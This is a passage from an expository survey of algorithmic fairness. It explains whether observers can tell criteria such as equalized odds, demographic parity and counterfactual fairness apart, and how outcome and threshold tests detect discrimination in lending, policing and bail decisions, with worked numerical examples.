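| 0.625 | 36 | 43 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.500 | 25 | 25 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.370 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| 0.326 | 5 | 0 | −6 | 20 |
| 0.293 | 0 | −4 | −10 | 22 |

As the threshold falls, the bank approves more people in Group 0, both those who would repay and those who would default, so the gaps in the first three rates all shrink, but each reaches zero at a different threshold. The bank that satisfies equal opportunity still has a five-point gap in approval rates, which an observer could detect with about 1,800 people per group. The gap in repayment rates moves in the opposite direction as the threshold falls.

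*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) finds a similar pattern in real classifiers. It tests eight bias-reduction methods on 32 tasks and finds that the resulting changes in the approval-rate gap, the true-positive-rate gap and the average of the two error-rate gaps were positively correlated. When the gaps narrowed, the privileged group's approval, true positive and false positive rates tended to fall while the other group's rose, much as they would if someone had moved the thresholds.

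*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) finds that fairness measures form two clusters, one containing ratios and differences of approval rates and the other containing most measures based on each group's accuracy. This suggests that an observer can more easily distinguish demographic parity from equalized odds than equalized odds from equal opportunity. However, the plotted correlations come from only two combinations of dataset and algorithm. On the Adult income data, the paper also finds a trade-off between true positive rates and a calibration measure for people with negative predictions. Different algorithms fell at different points on this trade-off, so their decisions did reflect how they balanced the two.

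Later research shows that the clusters can change. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh, 2021) compared 16 fairness measures by training thousands of classifiers on four datasets while varying the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data. The correlations between measures changed with the dataset and the type of model, and were generally weaker for neural networks than for simpler models. On the German Credit data, equal opportunity was strongly correlated with demographic parity in one test, while in another the correlation between equalized odds and predictive parity was 0.02.

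Correlations are a poor guide to whether the same decisions satisfy two criteria. For example, Anahideh and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false negative rates, but exactly the same decisions bring both gaps to zero, because a false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate.

Studies of whether measures reach the same verdict are more relevant. *Fair Enough* (2021) compares verdicts on seven datasets. Six were unfair by the average difference in error rates, but all seven were fair by an index of inequality between groups. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of such disagreements for face recognition and examines how conclusions change with the decision threshold. One of its datasets has no demographic labels, so the paper uses stand-ins for the groups.

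### How often several criteria nearly hold

The impossibility theorems matter less to a decision-maker who accepts small gaps. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and a bank has these rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 17% |
| Repayment among approved | 80% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 41% |

If the bank tolerates gaps of five points, it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. It still fails demographic parity, because its approval rates differ by almost nine points.

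Bell and colleagues searched for such compromises by counting the combinations of error rates and predictive values, in steps of one percentage point, that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations when they required exact equality, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when they allowed gaps of up to ten points. When they allowed gaps of up to five points, they found many combinations even with base rates that differed by up to 20 points, especially if both rates were near 50%.

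Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The results of Bell and colleagues are consistent with this and show that "approximately" can include differences that are common in practice.

They then looked for compromises in five real datasets, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute. In 29 of these, they could keep the gaps between groups in false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values small for at least one selection size. For commuting times in New York, this was possible when selecting between 5% and 55% of the people, even though the base rates of racial groups differed by almost 21 percentage points. But no selection size worked for the Ukrainian German exam, where the base rates of rural and urban students differed by about 18 points and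 few students had the outcome.

These results show only that such selections are possible. Bell and his co-authors found them with an optimisation program that was given everyone's outcome, and they say that finding a model to make such selections remains an open problem. An ordinary lender who follows predictive parity may therefore end up far from equalized odds, as COMPAS did. An observer with enough records can also distinguish a gap of four points from a gap of zero, even if the lender regards both as acceptable.

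In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) suggest that near-equality may also arise without anyone trying to achieve it. They trained many models on random resamples of the same data and compared their predictions for each person. For one type of model on the COMPAS data, the models split about evenly on nearly a quarter of defendants. They then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction for people on whom the models disagreed too much.

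The groups' error rates were close to equal in almost all the datasets tested, although the models were trained without a fairness goal. For new models trained on the COMPAS data, as opposed to the COMPAS tool itself, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. The rates were also close in mortgage records from New York (244,107 cases) and Texas (576,978 cases). An older version of the Adult data was one of two exceptions, with a gap in false negative rates of 6.3 points for individual models and 4.1 or 5.8 points for the combined ones.

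Leaving out the hardest cases makes prediction more accurate for the rest, which is one of the conditions under which the theorems allow the criteria to coincide. But the individual models trained on the COMPAS data made predictions for everyone and had an average gap of only 2.1 points, so leaving out hard cases cannot be the whole explanation. If base rates differ and error rates are nearly equal, Chouldechova's equation still implies a gap in predictive value, so an observer could tell these models from ones that satisfy predictive parity. It would be harder to tell whether the developer wanted equal error rates or only accuracy.

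Cooper and colleagues also found that individual models trained in the same way could have very different error rates for each group. An observer with millions of decisions from one model could measure its error rates precisely and still not know whether the developer aimed for them or they arose by chance from the training sample.

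## Whether counterfactual fairness can be told apart from demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness concerns whether, for example, a particular woman would have got a loan if she had been a man. A bank's records can't directly show this, though they can show whether it approves men and women at the same rate. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a challenge to Georgia's use of the death penalty. It held that a disparity between racial groups was not enough to prove discrimination, and required evidence that race had played a part. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) cites this as a sign that legal reasoning is counterfactual.

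Some researchers nevertheless argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically the same criterion. If they are right, an observer can test for counterfactual fairness just by comparing approval rates, but can never tell which of the two criteria a bank is following.

### Structural causal models

To say what would have happened to somebody in another group, we need a structural causal model. It contains observed variables, such as a person's group A and test score X. It also contains background variables, U, which cover whatever else makes people differ and which none of the observed variables cause. Finally, it has an equation that gives each observed variable's value from its causes. For example,

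X = αA + U

means that a person would score α points more in Group 1 than in Group 0.

Kusner and colleagues calculate a counterfactual in three steps. Suppose α is 10 and a member of Group 1 scores 16.

1. Infer the background variable from the facts. Here U = 16 − 10 = 6.
2. Change the person's group to A = 0.
3. Recalculate the score, which gives X = 6.

If the facts don't determine U, the first step gives a probability for each possible value. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing the group in this way leaves the probability of each decision the same. The simplest way to achieve this is to base decisions only on things that group membership does not influence, and Kusner and his co-authors prove that this always works.

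Counterfactual fairness sometimes requires the decision-maker to use the protected attribute. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer that knows the colour of each customer's car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that predicts accidents from colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships between these variables are linear, an insurer that uses both colour and race will subtract the effect of race on colour, so its prediction will depend only on aggressiveness. An observer who discovers that an insurer uses race therefore can't conclude that it violates counterfactual fairness.

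### From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity

The insurer that uses both colour and race also satisfies demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues assume that background variables are independent of group, and state that demographic parity then follows under two conditions. Group and features together must determine every background variable that the decision uses, and any observed variables it uses must be independent of group once those background variables are known. In the test-score example, a university that knows A and X can calculate U. If U has the same distribution in both groups, a rule that depends only on U will select the same share of each.

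Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove the implication without requiring an exact calculation of U. They assume only that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. In essence, their proof starts from the definition of counterfactual fairness, which requires that, among members of Group 1 with any given features, the share approved equals the share who would be approved as members of Group 0. Averaging over all features, Group 1's approval rate must equal the rate its members would have if they all belonged to Group 0. Because the two groups have the same distribution of background variables, that rate is Group 0's actual approval rate, so the two groups' actual rates must be equal.

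Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts this result for simple cases. But Silva, who helped write the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, points out that it does not hold in general. One exception arises when a decision uses something that is correlated with group but not caused by it. For instance, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) report in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that race is correlated with age in the COMPAS data. A judge who released defendants based on age alone would satisfy counterfactual fairness, because changing a defendant's race would not change their age, but release rates would generally differ by race.

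Another exception is a variant that Kusner and colleagues call path-dependent counterfactual fairness, which rules out only some of the ways the protected attribute can influence a decision. A university that treats department choice as a legitimate influence could satisfy this criterion while admitting different shares of men and women.

Outside these exceptions, unequal approval rates show that decisions are not counterfactually fair. The implications of equal rates are more controversial.

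### From demographic parity to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue the converse, that one can "trivially" modify any predictor that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. With a bank's predictions, for example, one can treat each person's prediction as that person's background variable and define a new predictor that outputs this variable. Demographic parity makes the predictions independent of group, as background variables should be. Changing someone's group in a causal model doesn't change their background variables, so it doesn't change the new prediction either.

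This argument lets Rosenblatt and Witter choose the causal model after they have seen the predictor. They acknowledge this, and note that a predictor can satisfy demographic parity and still violate counterfactual fairness if the causal model is fixed in advance. Silva objects that they confuse a mathematical construction with a real cause. Whether a woman would have got a loan as a man depends on how sex affects her life, and nobody can learn that by relabelling the bank's predictions.

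The following example shows the problem. Suppose U is symmetric about zero, so that −U has the same distribution as U, and consider two models of how group affects test scores:

- **Model 1:** X = αA + U.
- **Model 2:** X = U for people in Group 0, and X = α − U for people in Group 1.

Both models give the same distribution of scores in each group, but in Model 2 whatever helps a person in Group 0 would hurt the same person in Group 1. A university selects everyone for whom X − αA is greater than t. In the table, α is 10, t is 4, and each value of U is equally common. Scores are relative to the average in Group 0.

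| U | Score in Group 0 | Score in Group 1, Model 1 | Score in Group 1, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (selected) | 16 (selected) | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| −2 | −2 | 8 | 12 |
| −6 | −6 | 4 | 16 (selected) |

The university selects a quarter of each group in both models, so it satisfies demographic parity. In Model 1 it is also counterfactually fair, since people with U = 6 get in whichever group they belong to. In Model 2 it is not counterfactually fair, because people with U = 6 get in only as members of Group 0 and people with U = −6 only as members of Group 1, so everyone selected would have been rejected as a member of the other group. An observer who knows the university's entire rule and has unlimited records therefore can't tell whether the rule is counterfactually fair.

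Comparing applicants with similar scores doesn't distinguish the two models. In both, the university requires ten more points from Group 1. This looks like discrimination even in Model 1, where nobody's result depends on their group.

Silva gives a counterexample that also covers the cases in between. Suppose the scores a person would get in Group 0 and in Group 1 are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The university measures how many standard deviations each applicant is above their own group's average. This measure satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is. But if someone in Group 0 is z standard deviations above average, their position in Group 1 would have a mean of ρz and a variance of 1 − ρ², so it is sure to be the same only if ρ = 1. With normally distributed U, Model 1 is the case ρ = 1 and Model 2 is the case ρ = −1.

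If the university selects the top half of each group, the share of selected people who would also have got in as members of the other group is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π:

| Correlation ρ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would also have got in | 100% | 86% | 67% | 50% | 0% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from records because each person has a score in only one group. Randomly assigning people to groups, even if it were possible, would not help, since each person would still be in only one.

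Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiments involve a similar adjustment. They compared three algorithms meant to achieve counterfactual fairness with two simpler ones, and report that the simpler ones were fairer and more accurate. One of the simpler algorithms rescales each group's predictions to the same average and spread, which guarantees counterfactual fairness only if ρ is 1. Silva also complains that Rosenblatt and Witter replaced one of the original algorithms with a model that merely leaves out the protected attribute.

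Silva concludes that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as that changing group would shift everyone's score by the same amount. Model 2 and a perfect correlation are both far-fetched. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask what his life would have been like if he were white. His record might have been much better, slightly better or worse, depending on whether his parents would also have been white and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Another defendant's record might have changed differently.

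Silva's objection seems decisive for an observer. Rosenblatt and Witter show that someone can always invent a causal model in which equal approval rates are counterfactually fair, but the observer wants to know about the people who actually applied. Their argument does show how two aims can lead to the same rule. A university that wants demographic parity and prefers high scorers will adjust scores by α, and so will one that wants counterfactual fairness and believes Model 1. Even an observer who learned that Model 1 was true could not tell these universities apart.

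### Why a causal diagram is not enough

Plečko and Bareinboim use a similar pair of models to show that the difficulty is general. A start-up company pays people according to their performance but gives men an extra unit of salary. Women perform one unit better on average, so men and women earn the same on average. In one model, every man would have performed one unit better as a woman but lost the extra unit of salary, so his pay would have been the same. Salaries are counterfactually fair in this model, even though the company pays men extra for being men. In the other model, a change of sex also reverses each employee's personal strengths and weaknesses, as in Model 2, so almost everyone's pay would change. The two models produce the same data and have the same causal diagram.

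A causal diagram shows which variables influence which, but not how each person would respond. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that if the protected attribute affects decisions through any intermediate variable, the quantities behind counterfactual fairness are not identifiable from observational data, even when the observer knows the full diagram and there are no hidden common causes. With a suitable diagram, an observer can still work out how much average pay would change if everyone were male, but an average change of zero may hide large gains for some people and large losses for others.

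They add that specifying the complete model would require reading decision-makers' minds or getting access to a company's internal systems. Even that would not be enough in the university example, because the observer already knows the rule but does not know how the applicants would have differed.

### A criterion based on the effects of decisions

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose a criterion that requires a decision-maker to treat groups equally among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. Applying this criterion, called principal fairness, doesn't involve asking what people would be like in another group. In their example, a judge decides whether to detain people awaiting trial, and the outcome is whether they commit a new crime before trial. The example allows for crimes committed in detention.

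| Would commit a new crime | Group 1: people | Group 1: detained | Group 0: people | Group 0: detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 150 | 80% | 100 | 80% |
| Only if released | 140 | 50% | 160 | 50% |
| Only if detained | 60 | 50% | 40 | 50% |
| In neither case | 150 | 20% | 200 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness because the two groups have the same detention rate in every row. However, the judge detains 50% of Group 1 and 44% of Group 0, which violates demographic parity. The decisions also violate equalized odds and predictive parity. An observer who knew each person's row could easily distinguish principal fairness from these criteria. But nobody can see a person's row, because we only find out what each person does after the decision they actually received.

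*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) proves that principal fairness is not identifiable even from experiments. If a court detained or released members of Group 1 at random, it would find that 42% commit a new crime if detained and 58% if released. The 16-point gap is the share who would commit a crime only if released minus the share who would do so only if detained. Those shares could be 16% and 0%, 58% and 42%, or any pair in between with the same gap. In the table they are 28% and 12%.

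The problem disappears if detention never causes anyone to commit a crime, an assumption called monotonicity. The third row is then empty, and the experiment determines how many people are in each of the other rows. Imai and Jiang think monotonicity is plausible in many settings, but it can fail. For example, some patients die from surgery but would have survived without it.

If monotonicity is false, assuming it can make a fair judge look unfair. An observer who assumed it for these figures would calculate that 210 members of Group 1 and 240 members of Group 0 would commit no crime whether or not they were detained, and that the judge detained 60 of them in each group. The detention rates for these people would appear to be 29% in Group 1 and 25% in Group 0, when both are actually 20%.

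### What the Berkeley data can test

Observers can still test some causal hypotheses, though passing a test may be very weak evidence for a hypothesis. Bhadane and colleagues demonstrate such a test with the records of Berkeley's 12,763 applicants in 1973, when men had a higher overall admission rate than women. They assume that no hidden factor influences both sex and either department choice or admission, and that the data are not a biased selection of applicants. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness in its original sense implies demographic parity, so the gap in admission rates is evidence that Berkeley violated counterfactual fairness.

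But the gap may come entirely from the departments that men and women chose. Bhadane and colleagues test for a direct effect of sex while allowing for hidden factors, such as technical skill. For each department, they calculate the share of all men who applied there and got in, and the same share for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for people who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect, the two larger shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

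To see why, suppose that 60% of all men apply to physics and get in, while 60% of all women apply to physics and are rejected. If sex had no direct effect, the physics department would make the same decision about each person whether that person was a man or a woman. Since hidden factors have the same distribution among men and women, the department would admit at least 60% of all people if they applied and reject at least 60%, which is impossible.

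The researchers applied this test to the six largest departments. They generated a million sets of application and admission rates that were plausible given the admission records, and all of them satisfied the inequality. They concluded that the data cannot settle whether admissions were fair.

This is the right conclusion, because the test would miss even extreme discrimination. A department can fail only if the shares of men and women who apply to it add up to more than 100%, which is unlikely when applicants can choose between six departments. If 40% of men and 40% of women applied to a department, it would pass even if it admitted every man and rejected every woman. The men who applied might have been the ones with the right skills. Path-dependent counterfactual fairness leads to the same test, so the Berkeley data can't distinguish it from the absence of a direct effect either.

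### When counterfactual fairness requires a lottery

Under some causal models, counterfactual fairness would be easy to recognise. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that knows only its applicants' race and test scores. Race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect their scores, and the college wants to keep this influence out of admissions. It must therefore admit the same share of applicants with a given race and score as it would if they had the scores that the other group's opportunities would have given them.

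Assume that a person with any given score might have had any other score in the other group. The college must then give every applicant the same chance of admission:

1. Find the applicants with the highest chance of admission, and suppose that this chance is 70%.
2. In the other group, these applicants would have a mixture of all possible scores. Their average chance of admission must still be 70%. Nobody's chance is higher than 70%, so everyone in the other group must have a chance of exactly 70%.
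3. Any other applicant from the first group would also have a 70% chance in the other group, so they must have a 70% chance in their own.

The college therefore has to run a lottery. If it also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could favour older or younger applicants but still could not use test scores.

The result depends on how predictable the counterfactual scores are. If changing race shifts every score by the same amount, the college can use a different threshold for each group, as in Model 1. In Silva's example, these thresholds are counterfactually fair when ρ = 1. For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, only a lottery is counterfactually fair, so a small change in an untestable assumption completely changes what the criterion requires.

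An observer who thinks that individual scores would change unpredictably can infer that a college violates counterfactual fairness if it favours high scorers. By that test, almost every selective college would violate it. But a lottery would not show that a college was following counterfactual fairness, because a lottery also satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and principal fairness. The college might also be using a lottery because it doesn't know how to rank its applicants.

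Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found a policy that produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery. A college that wanted either would therefore have a strong reason not to follow this criterion, even if it liked the idea.

### When counterfactual fairness matches other criteria

Whether counterfactual fairness looks like demographic parity also depends on how people come to be in the data. Anthis and Veitch assume that group membership does not cause the outcome, so that any correlation between the two comes from the way the data arose. They also assume that nothing else in the model causes group membership, and that causal influences don't cancel out exactly. Counterfactual fairness then matches a different group criterion in each of three situations:

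- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits one. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** A hospital has laboratory results only for people who took a test, and both sick people and wealthy people are more likely to take it. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group affect whether they join. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which here means that people who receive the same decision have the same average outcome in each group.

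Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult income data with an invented protected attribute. They introduced each kind of bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair predictor, which averages the predictions a person would get as a member of each group. The table shows the size of the gap between groups on each criterion.

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
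|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
| Selection on the features | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the only gap close to zero is the one the theory predicts. An observer who knew that the data were selected on the outcome could therefore distinguish a counterfactually fair predictor from one that satisfied demographic parity. This doesn't contradict Rosenblatt and Witter, because their proof assumes that background variables are independent of group. Selection can make these variables correlated with group among the people in the data, even if they are independent of it in the whole population.

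The assumption that influences don't cancel is more troublesome, as it was for the two scenarios of Hardt and colleagues. A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies the matching group criterion even without this assumption, so a large gap on that criterion is good evidence against counterfactual fairness. But inferring counterfactual fairness from the group criterion does require the assumption. In Model 2, the university's adjustment violates it by cancelling the average effect of group on scores, which equalises the selection rates even though group still changes individual results.

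## What the decision-maker knew, believed and expected

A bank might refuse a woman a loan because it doubts that she will repay, or because it holds women to a higher standard than men. Its records show the same refusal either way. To work out the bank's standard, an observer has to make assumptions about what the bank knew about her, believed about people like her and expected the loan to achieve.

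### Becker's outcome test

The economist Gary Becker's outcome test seems to avoid this problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain the reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Even if one group is less creditworthy overall, a lender who treats everyone alike should find that borrowers from that group repay as often as other borrowers. If they repay more often, the lender is probably accepting only exceptionally good applicants from that group.

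Kasy (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that the test can show that an employer is sacrificing profit to favour a group only under the strong assumption that the employer knows nothing about applicants except their group.

Employers and lenders usually know more than that, so the test would give the wrong answer for the first section's table. For a simpler example, suppose half of Group 0 has a 60% chance of repaying, half of Group 1 has a 90% chance, and everyone else has a 20% chance. A bank with a single threshold of 0.5 approves half of each group. Of the people it approves, 60% repay in Group 0 and 90% in Group 1. The outcome test suggests that the bank demands more from Group 1, but it applies the same threshold to both groups.

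The test goes wrong because it averages over everyone above the threshold, while the threshold only affects people close to it. This is the problem of infra-marginality. The real bias could even be against the other group, because a bank that required a 55% chance from Group 0 and only a 30% chance from Group 1 would approve exactly the same people.

One response was that such differences between people disappear. Simoiu and her co-authors describe an economic model in which drivers weigh the benefits of carrying contraband against the risk of a police search, while officers weigh the benefits of finding it against the cost of searching. Once both sides have adjusted, the share of searches that succeed equals the officers' threshold, so the outcome test works. Critics replied that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely the police are to search them.

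### Estimating thresholds from police searches

Comparing decision rates as well as success rates doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues give an example with two groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search any driver whose chance of carrying contraband exceeds the threshold for their group, so the group with the lower threshold is treated worse.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
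| Share searched | 71% | 64% |
| Share of searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Threshold in Situation A | 30% | 35% |
| Threshold in Situation B | 30% | 25% |

The police search red drivers more often, and those searches succeed less often, which suggests that officers need less evidence to search red drivers. This is true in Situation A, but in Situation B they need less evidence to search blue drivers, even though the search and success rates are the same in both situations. Searches of blue drivers still succeed more often in Situation B because officers can more easily tell which blue drivers are carrying something. This could easily happen in practice. For example, innocent people in one group may expect discrimination and act nervously, making them harder to distinguish from the guilty.

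Simoiu and her co-authors therefore developed the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds directly. For each race in each police department, an observer knows two numbers, the search rate and the success rate, but doesn't know three others: the threshold, the average chance that a driver has contraband, and how much that chance varies from driver to driver.

To reduce the number of unknowns, the test assumes that race and department have separate effects on the average and the variation. The difference between Black and white drivers in how likely they are to have contraband, measured on a suitable scale, must therefore be the same in every department. With 100 departments and four races, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, and the observer has 800 rates to estimate them from.

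The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Share searched | Share of searches that find contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test finds discrimination against Black, Hispanic and Asian drivers. The threshold test finds it against Black and Hispanic drivers, but its estimates for Asian and white drivers are too close to show whether Asian drivers also face discrimination.

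The two tests conflict most in cities like Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test therefore suggests a bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite, with estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. This may be because stopped Black drivers had contraband in plain view more often than stopped white drivers did, which makes searches easy and likely to succeed. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers.

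The fitted model reproduces the search rates almost perfectly and the success rates fairly well. This fit is weak evidence for the estimated thresholds, because Situations A and B show that opposite thresholds can produce the same rates. The test also cannot show why thresholds differ. If officers need less evidence to search people at night, and stop more Black drivers at night, Black drivers will face a lower average threshold even if race makes no difference to the officers.

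*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a later version that runs much faster. Researchers have also applied the approach to tens of millions of stops across the United States.

### A test with weaker assumptions

Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of its model and that the data alone do not identify its estimates. They propose a simpler test, which indicates discrimination against a group of loan applicants only if the bank approves a smaller share of that group than of other applicants and the group's borrowers repay more often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

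This test also assumes that, as the chance of repaying increases, the share of applicants who belong to Group 1 either always rises or always falls. Now suppose the bank's threshold for Group 1 is no higher than its threshold for Group 0.

- If Group 1 has the higher base rate, the assumption implies that at least as large a share of Group 1 as of Group 0 is above any given threshold. Its approval rate can't be lower than Group 0's.
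- If Group 1 has the lower base rate, the assumption implies that its members above any given threshold repay no more often than Group 0's. Lowering the threshold for Group 1 can only reduce its repayment rate, so that rate can't be higher than Group 0's.

If Group 1 has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than the other group, it must also have a higher threshold.

The assumption holds in Situation A and fails in Situation B, where blue drivers are more common at both extremes of risk. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, give a similar example with loans. A bank applies the same 50% threshold to everybody. It lends to 50% of one group, and 62% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 38% of the other group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. The test would wrongly report discrimination against the second group, whose members' chances of repaying are more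 spread out.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption against data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it held approximately in all four. In simulations based on these data, when the test gave a result, it almost always pointed in the right direction. However, they had to estimate people's risks from incomplete records, such as the repayments of people who had received loans.

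They then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all other cases. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. Gaebler and Goel could not check their assumption on these stops, because officers recorded many details only when they searched.

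If the assumption holds, the test is good evidence of a double standard. It does not measure how far apart the thresholds are, which an observer would need to know to work out what the decision-maker was aiming for.

### Information the observer lacks

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, based on the records an observer has. The bank has also read the applicants' bank statements, which are more informative about Group 1.

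| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Better prospects | 50 people with an 80% chance | 80 people with a 55% chance |
| Worse prospects | 50 people with a 20% chance | 20 people with a 30% chance |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 50 people in Group 1, of whom 80% repay, and 80 people in Group 0, of whom 55% repay. Because Group 1 has fewer approvals and better repayment, the robust test wrongly indicates discrimination against it. Inverse decision theory would not help, since the observer doesn't know the probabilities the bank acted on.

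If the bank raised its threshold to 0.6, it would still approve 50 people in Group 1 but nobody in Group 0. Poor information about a group can therefore help or harm its members, depending on how cautious the bank is. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, use the term "statistical discrimination" for cases where a rational decision-maker's information leads to unfair outcomes, even though the decision-maker doesn't intend to discriminate.

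Such differences in information can also result from discrimination. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which lenders ignored signs that individual applicants were creditworthy to justify refusing loans to racial minorities. Whether an observer finds a double standard depends on which information they assume the lenders used, as with the bank in Scenario I.

In experiments, researchers can sometimes test for prejudice without knowing what decision-makers had learned about individuals. Martin and Marx (2021), in *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments*, give conditions on average outcomes that, if met, are evidence of prejudice whatever the decision-makers had learned. They illustrate the test with two experiments, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with fictitious résumés.

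### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

The selective labels problem also affects bail decisions, because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have come back to court. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They used records of about 1.46 million New York City court hearings between 2008 and 2013, and defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

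The study tests whether judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate among those who would commit misconduct if released, and also among those who would not. If they do, the judges satisfy equalized odds. The study combines the racial gaps in release rates for these two groups into a weighted average, which could in principle be zero because the gaps cancel out.

The method relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. A judge who released everyone would reveal the average risk of misconduct in each group. No judge releases everyone, but some come close, and the researchers extrapolated from them.

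Suppose, as an invented example, that in one group, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 14%, 16% and 18% of the people they release. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives a misconduct rate of 20%. For the judge who releases 80%, the people who are released and commit misconduct make up 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8% of all the judge's defendants. Since 20% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, the judge releases 12.8/20 = 64% of those who would. The same calculation shows that the judge releases 84% of those who would not. Repeating this for the other group gives the two gaps.

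In New York, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 4.2 points of this gap, or 62%, would remain between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They attribute the rest to differences in risk.

This result requires the right extrapolation, but not a model of how judges think. Without extrapolation, the decisions of the example's most lenient judges show only that between 16.2% and 26.2% of defendants would commit misconduct if released, because anywhere from none to all of the detained 10% might have done so. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a similar problem for algorithms. If past selection depended on information that an algorithm doesn't have, the data may determine the algorithm's accuracy only to within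 a range.

Arnold and his co-authors also had to decide what judges were supposed to predict. New York law required judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, not whether they would commit new crimes. The main finding held under other definitions of misconduct, but in another court, a different choice of what judges should predict could make a judge who was following the law look biased.

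The 4.2-point gap could have several causes. To separate them, the researchers added a model of judges' preferences and skill at predicting misconduct. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. In the model, a higher average risk among Black defendants widened the gap, while less precise information about their individual risks narrowed it. These conclusions about judges' minds depend on more assumptions than the estimate of the gap does.

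### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

Suppose a bank wants only to make as few mistakes as possible, so it lends to anyone it thinks has at least a 50% chance of repaying. It underestimates the chances of everyone in Group 1 by ten percentage points and overestimates those of everyone in Group 0 by the same amount. An observer who knows the true chances will see thresholds of 60% for Group 1 and 40% for Group 0.

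A bank with accurate beliefs that wants to narrow the gap in approval rates could set the same thresholds, and so could a bank that dislikes Group 1. More decisions on the same applicants would not distinguish between these banks. A change in base rates or group sizes would also not distinguish the mistaken bank from one with unequal costs, if the mistaken bank kept making the same mistakes.

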